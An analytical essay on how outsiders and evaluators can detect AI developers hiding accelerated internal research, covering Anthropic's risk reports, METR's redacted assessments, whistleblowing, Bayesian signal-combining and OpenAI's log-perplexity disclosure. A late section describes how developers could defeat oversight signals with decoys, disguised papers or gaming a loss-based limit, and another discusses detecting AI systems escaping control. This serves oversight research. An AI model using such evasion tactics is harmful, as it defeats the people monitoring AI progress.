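On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models. According to the public version, AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

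The number two matters because Anthropic's safety rules contain a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra explains, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI research by AI is a plausible cause. Over three months, Anthropic and METR described the company's position like this:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Description of research speed |
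|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk report, public version | Significantly faster, but less than twice as fast |
| August | Risk report, private version | Just below twice as fast, possibly above |
| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| Early November | Securities filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About twice as fast, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
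| 10 November | Amended securities filing | Anthropic has met the threshold |

Someone who read only the public report in August would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was still some way from the threshold. "Less than twice" could mean 1.2 times or 1.97 times. At 1.5 times its old rate, a company makes 18 months of its earlier progress in a year, and at 1.97 times it makes almost 24. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) described early signs of acceleration and repeated that the company did not yet believe its work was going twice as fast. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's close reading of the report, noted that Anthropic was less sure than before that the risk from automated research was low, partly because its best tests had become too easy. So a careful reader could learn that Anthropic was uncertain, but not how close its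 central estimate was to two.

Other public evidence pointed to a larger speed-up, though not clearly. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's statement that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good as before, Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled what each researcher could do, though some colleagues disagreed. With *a* = 0.5 and compute unchanged, doubling researchers' labour speeds up research by 1.4 times, so this evidence was consistent with the public report. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

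Anthropic's public sentence, which called the speed-up less than two, was true of its central estimate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Protecting a method seems a poor reason for leaving out the private wording, because a rival couldn't learn how to achieve the speed-up from the number 1.97, and Anthropic let METR publish that number in November. The public report was closer to the private evidence on the danger itself. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, even though it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

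The securities filings went further than the risk report. This may be because a company can be sued for misleading investors, but the filings also came later, after the models had improved. Companies tend to list remote risks in such filings to protect themselves, so a sentence about what "may" happen is weak evidence by itself. The filing of 10 November was firmer, but Anthropic based it on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Four days earlier, Cotra had concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed the threshold.

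### Is redacted access better than none?

Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos caused a single jump in ability and that progress otherwise continued at its old speed. METR had access to newer, unreleased models, which made a lasting change in speed look more likely. METR could also rule out faster growth in training compute, which outsiders could not do from satellite images.

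Anthropic could remove evidence from the assessment but not change METR's main conclusions. Readers can therefore be confident about what METR concluded, but they have little basis for checking whether it was right. Suppose a reader thinks METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if there had been one and 20% of the time if there had not. A report of a doubling would then have a likelihood ratio of 4 and raise the reader's estimate of the probability of a doubling from 30% to about 63%. If other researchers could have examined the evidence, they might have found errors or made the conclusion much more certain.

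Anthropic also controlled what METR could examine. It could decline individual requests, and partway through the review it dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between improving capabilities and safety research. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so Anthropic did not suppress a finding, but it presumably already knew the answer. The sponsor of a drug trial registers its questions in advance, so the public can see if it drops one. The public learned of the dropped compute check only because METR disclosed it.

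Evaluators may also soften their conclusions to keep access. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

METR's record suggests that it will criticise Anthropic anyway. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claims about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and vague questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report also rested largely on evidence that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards.

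The terms of these assessments have varied. For a short assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 that METR (2026) published in September, METR wrote the first draft and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the text. The evidence came mainly from Anthropic and included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. In the November assessment, Anthropic could delete information but METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, so readers can trust the wording more than in September's.

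In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a longer arrangement that gave METR staff access like that of employees. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic can still require redactions.

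Someone with legal authority could see the full evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give lawmakers the unredacted report. His *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, could have asked for an outside review of the August risk report but had not. Congress and the Trust would both be closer to the FDA's position than METR is, since a company can't end their right to ask questions by withdrawing an invitation.

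### Whistleblowers and interviews

Employees can reveal things that a company has not shown an evaluator. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in the RAISE Act. Charnock and colleagues also propose that developers describe their internal channels for raising concerns, so that outsiders can judge whether staff have a safe way to report a problem.

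These channels would be especially important if governments agreed to limit AI research itself. Inspectors could watch large data centres, but a small team might do banned research on a modest number of chips. Whistleblowers and staff interviews, which Baker and colleagues suggest for checking known sites, could help uncover such work, since several people would usually know about it and any of them might report it.

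If *n* people know a secret and each has a probability *p* of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1%, the chance is about 5% for a team of five, 39% for 50 people and 87% for 200. The formula assumes that people decide independently. If they all trust the same manager or fear the same punishment, the chance for a large team is much lower. A company can also reduce the chance by telling fewer people what a project is for. Legal protection raises *p*, and would help most if it covered everyone likely to know.

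Interviews do not depend on anyone volunteering, but inspectors have to reach the right people. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 researchers know about forbidden work and inspectors interview 15 researchers at random. The chance of meeting at least one who knows is 26%. If the inspectors can narrow the search to a department of 100 that contains all 20, the chance rises to 97%. If the company picks the 15, it could be zero. Inspectors therefore need a staff list, some idea of who works on what, and the right to choose whom they meet. They also need a way to check the answers, because someone who knows may lie.

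Anthropic employees interviewed by METR disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, although they presumably answered honestly. But whether a team ran a particular experiment has a definite answer, and inspectors can compare several people's replies with computer logs. Interviews are therefore probably better for checking whether a company obeyed a limit than for measuring how fast its research is going.

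Someone must also be able to investigate an employee's report. Kwon and Casper found that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act creates an independent way to verify what companies tell the state.

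## How well do the signals work when combined?

Few outsiders can interview a developer's staff or read its computer logs. Most have to combine weak public signals, such as a halt in publications on a topic, a cluster of job adverts or a surprising proof. Three weak signals together can be strong evidence, but if they have the same cause, they may be hardly better than one.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

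Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives the amount by which new evidence should change an estimate. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, because the claim is true once for every nine times it is false. The formula is

*odds after the evidence* = *odds before* × *LR₁* × *LR₂* × *LR₃*

where each *LR* is the likelihood ratio of one signal.

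In an invented example, one developer in ten is hiding internal results more than six months ahead of anything outsiders know about. An outsider sees three signals at one company: it has stopped publishing on an important topic (likelihood ratio 3), its job adverts have become vaguer (2), and several of its specialists have stopped speaking at conferences (1.5). The ratios multiply to 9, which raises the odds that the company is hiding such results from 1:9 to 1:1, or from a probability of 10% to 50%.

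The starting estimate matters as much as the signals. The same evidence would raise an estimate of 2% to only 16%, but one of 30% to 79%. Nobody has a reliable base rate for hidden leads, because the known cases include only leads that later became public.

### When several signals have one cause

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is correct only if the signals are independent among developers hiding a lead and also among those that aren't. A new secrecy policy could produce all three signals. Suppose 60% of developers hiding a lead adopt such a policy, and so do 20% of the others, perhaps because they fear hackers. Evidence of the policy then has a likelihood ratio of 3.

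Suppose also that every company with the policy shows all three signals. Suppose that among companies without it, none goes silent on an important topic, a sixth post vague adverts, and three-eighths have missing speakers. These rates give the ratios of 2 and 1.5 above. Once we know from the silence that a company has the policy, the adverts and missing speakers add no information. Only the strongest signal, silence, changes the odds of withholding. They rise to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%.

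Real signals usually overlap partly, so the answer tends to lie between these two figures. An outsider can check for overlap by asking whether one ordinary decision would have produced both signals. A single publication rule can reduce a company's paper count, its citations of its own methods and the output of its best-known researchers, so these are close to one signal. A power company's records and a former employee's account are much less likely to have the same cause.

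Signals that do not appear are also evidence. Suppose an outsider watches 20 independent indicators, each of which appears at 30% of developers hiding a lead and 20% of the others. An indicator that appears has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and one that does not has a ratio of 0.875. If three appear, counting only those three raises the estimated probability that a developer is hiding a lead from 10% to 27%. Also counting the 17 absent ones lowers it to about 4%. Reporters seldom write about indicators that did not appear, so a reader of three alarming stories cannot tell which calculation applies.

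### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models, which have finished pretraining but not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Outsiders had never seen this measure of OpenAI's progress, so we can now check their earlier conclusions against it.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 25% would score 1.39, and one that always gave it 50% would score 0.69. Researchers also call this number the pretraining loss. According to Weights & Biases, a company that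 makes machine learning tools, OpenAI described loss and perplexity as core metrics when it discussed how it trained GPT-4.5.

OpenAI tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the scores, leaving out one unreleased model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and at a rate of 17% a year after it. On these lines, the score fell further in the nine months to mid-November than in the previous three years.

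OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave his reasons in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wanted developers to compare models by this measure and base shared safety standards on it, and he thought this was urgent enough to justify giving competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". The figures show OpenAI's position but not its methods, so publishing them probably harmed the company less than a paper on its training would have.

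### Objections to the curve

The figure of seven is unstable because it comes from dividing by a very small earlier slope. If that slope had been 0.039 a year, the later one would be four times as steep, and if it had been 0.016, the later one would be ten times as steep. METR now gives a range of four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The difference between the slopes is steadier, at 0.12 to 0.14 a year whether the ratio is four, seven or ten.

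A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 1,000. If the old tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, the average loss per token is 1.0. If the new one splits it into 950 longer tokens, the average is about 1.05, although the model is no worse. Without a correction, the switch would have hidden some progress and made the years before 2026 look too flat. It could not have caused the break in February 2026, because GPT-4o came out in May 2024.

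The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, but noted that OpenAI had admitted the set of test code was small. The small size matters less because all the models were tested on the same code, so an unusually easy selection would have lowered all their scores.

The choice of text is a more serious problem. A developer that puts more code into its training data will get a lower loss on code, even if the model improves little at anything else. Losses are not comparable between models trained on different data, so Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, scored models on ten fairly easy tests instead. They trained the models with different combinations of public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data had improved compute efficiency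 12-fold, and better recipes 3.7-fold. Their experiments used only about one fifty-millionth of the compute that went into Grok 4. But if OpenAI's gains also came mainly from data, a test on a single kind of text could easily be misleading about them.

The two straight lines also leave out an exception, GPT-4.5, which Mowshowitz points out has a score similar to GPT-5.5's. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, came out in February 2025, so OpenAI had reached that level at least a year before it released GPT-5.5. Plotting only record scores would move part of the improvement back to early 2025, but the later fall from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra would remain.

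### Why other measures did not bend

Log-perplexity also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gap equals about 19 months of progress at the Epoch index's recent pace of 14 points a year, and much of it came from reinforcement learning.

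The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but neither the Epoch index nor a similar METR index showed a break. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers suggested an explanation on 5 December. Models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and both indices let a model write a great deal before it answers. A model can therefore score higher by reasoning for longer, even with almost the same loss. The researchers offered this only as a hypothesis, in a note that had received less review than METR's main research.

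Their suggestion fits the earlier history. Epoch AI found that capabilities improved faster when reasoning models arrived, although one of its measures showed no speedup, perhaps because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still growing in November 2026, that the slope of OpenAI's scores on the index roughly doubled in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. OpenAI's scores may have risen steadily in 2026 because better pretraining replaced reinforcement learning as the main source of gains, in which case the index alone would not have shown outsiders the change.

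Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. METR thought Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, but the speed-up was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had still been falling before then, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their scores are not comparable. Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, suspected Anthropic had redacted loss figures from METR's assessment a month earlier, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic made some of the redacted evidence public within 30 days.

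The figures do not show why OpenAI's loss fell. AI R&D acceleration is one possibility. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposes a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained several larger models with compute it had not been able to use well before. If this is right, the loss should fall in a few large steps and then more slowly, whereas if AI is speeding up the research, the loss should keep falling at least as quickly. Raschka would like to see the same scores plotted against training compute, which would help to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

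### What outsiders had worked out by November

Outsiders had been arguing for two years about whether scaling up pretraining still produced gains. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains had plateaued. Raschka argued in 2025 that they had not plateaued. In December 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI was developing a model called Garlic after fixing problems in an earlier pretraining effort.

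The clearest public hint came around March 2026, when the loss was starting to fall faster. According to gw, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a new model, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition. But Brockman was promoting a product, and companies often describe new models this way, so outsiders had little reason to give the remark much weight.

Early in 2026, some other forecasters thought that the easy gains from reinforcement learning would soon run out, that pretraining would contribute little, and that time horizons would go back to doubling every seven months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months.

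METR looked for signs of faster research throughout this period. Its *Notes* include studies of a public contest to train a small language model quickly (April), how much code Anthropic's staff were writing (July), and the rate of discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms (August). None of these measured the loss of a frontier model. In September, Epoch AI still described a steady rise of 14 points a year on its index.

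Suppose someone in the autumn of 2026 had used this record to estimate whether OpenAI's pretraining was improving several times faster than before, starting from a probability of 20%. The Information's report might have a likelihood ratio of 2 and Brockman's remark one of 1.8. Epoch AI's steady index is evidence against the speedup, with a ratio of perhaps 0.6. Applying all three gives about 35%. But the report and the remark both came from people at OpenAI who were hopeful about the same work, and counting them as one signal with a ratio of 2 gives 23%. These ratios are guesses, but no reasonable values would have made the public record decisive.

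So outsiders missed the change in pretraining, although many of the models that came out of it were already on sale:

| What there was to know | When outsiders could know it |
|---|---|
| What GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could do | From each model's release |
| That OpenAI thought its pretraining had recovered | December 2025 to March 2026, from a press report and Brockman's remark |
| How fast the loss was falling | 22 November 2026 |
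| That an internal model had a lower loss still | 22 November 2026 |
| Why the loss fell | Still unknown |

OpenAI mainly hid its measurements, and with them the source of its progress. This matters to forecasters because better pretraining and longer reasoning may have very different amounts of room left to improve. Customers who only wanted to know how good the models were lost little, apart from access to the internal model.

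### The Q* rumours

In November 2023 several signals seemed to point to a breakthrough at OpenAI. On 16 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a business summit that he had recently been in the room as researchers pushed the frontier of discovery forward. The next day the board fired him without a detailed explanation. On 22 November Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity, and that some staff thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough. The Q* model could solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board had never received it.

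Many people concluded that OpenAI was close to building AI as capable as humans and that the board had fired Altman for that reason. Later evidence supports neither conclusion. An outside law firm reviewed the firing, and OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about safety or the pace of development. The summary should be read with some caution because OpenAI commissioned the review.

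The project was real. Reuters reported in July 2024 that Q* had become a project called Strawberry, and that September OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. Reasoning models produced much of the progress over the next two years. The rumours were right that OpenAI had found something important about ten months before the public could use it, but wrong about how close and how dangerous it was.

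People went wrong partly by counting the same evidence twice. They treated the firing as evidence that Q* was dangerous, and the danger of Q* as the explanation for the firing. Boards fire chief executives for many reasons, so the firing had a likelihood ratio not much above 1. The other evidence was an unseen letter, an excited remark by Altman, and a model that could do school mathematics. Hundreds of articles repeated these facts without adding new ones.

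### How developers can defeat a signal

A signal becomes less useful once developers know that outsiders are watching it. Suppose unusual clusters of job adverts appear at 60% of developers with a secret project and 20% of the others, a ratio of 3. If three-quarters of the secretive developers that used to post such adverts start recruiting through private contacts instead, the first figure drops to 15% and the ratio to 0.75. A cluster would then be slight evidence against a secret project. An outsider who kept using the old ratio would wrongly treat a cluster as evidence of a secret project and the absence of one as reassuring.

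Decoys weaken a signal differently, by making it common among developers without a secret project. A company that is behind its rivals might advertise for specialists it doesn't need, either to impress investors or to mislead competitors. If clusters of adverts appeared at 50% of these developers, the ratio for clusters would fall from 3 to 1.2. Decoy adverts are cheap, but they waste applicants' and recruiters' time, and a company that sells shares could be sued if it misled investors with them.

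A developer can withhold research without lowering its paper count. If a team writes 12 papers a year and three contain valuable methods, it can replace those three with papers on minor results and still publish 12. IBM did something similar when it published many papers on copper but left out its plating process. Outsiders can catch this only by reading the papers closely, and few people outside rival companies know enough to do so.

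Developers could evade a rule based on log-perplexity too. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the disclosure but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he was writing about a rival's proposal. As Lorica summarises the argument, developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A developer could stay below the limit while its models kept improving. It could also make its progress look slower by measuring loss on a kind of text that it had barely trained on.

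Evidence is harder to fake when it comes from many organisations. A developer writes its own job adverts and papers, but a large data centre also leaves records with a power company, a local government and several suppliers. Records made before a developer had reason to deceive are also more trustworthy, so archived copies of old job postings are better evidence than new ones. Publishing a list of the best signals, however, tells developers what to hide.

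### What open-source intelligence cannot reach

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied whether open-source intelligence, which is research that uses only publicly available material, could detect AI systems operating outside human control. Detecting withheld research is a different problem, but it involves many of the same records. The researchers interviewed 14 experts and rated 12 kinds of trace on how feasible they are to observe and how useful they would be. Five had high feasibility, six medium and one low.

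The table gives some of the traces they discussed and, in the last column, the closest equivalent for withheld research:

| Trace | Feasibility | Equivalent for withheld research |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Chip orders, building permits and share prospectuses |
| Activity in public code repositories | High | Mentions of unreleased models in published code |
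| Network traffic to the companies that run AI models | Medium | None, if a developer runs the model on its own network |
| Unexpected connections, or copies of a system, across infrastructure | Low, but high with regulatory access | Use of an internal model by teams that have not disclosed it |
| Model telemetry (automatic records of what a model does) and internal logs | Closed to the public | How much of the research AI agents are doing |

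The traces that outsiders can see most easily tend to be less informative. Bollinger and colleagues rated filings and code repositories only medium in value, and wrote that many of the most revealing traces are proprietary. They rated activity too fast for a human low in value because it is easy to imitate. These ratings are expert opinion, since they had no confirmed case of an AI system escaping control to test them on.

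Their most promising method, watching traffic to the large cloud providers, would work badly for internal deployment. A powerful agent usually has to send its requests to one of these few providers, but when a developer's own staff use an unreleased model, the requests may never leave the developer's network. Bollinger and colleagues found that outsiders can observe less as an AI system moves from the cloud to its owner's machines. They see open-source investigation as a complement to other methods, useful partly for making the case that regulators should have access to private records. OpenAI's loss figures were private records of this kind until the company chose to publish them.
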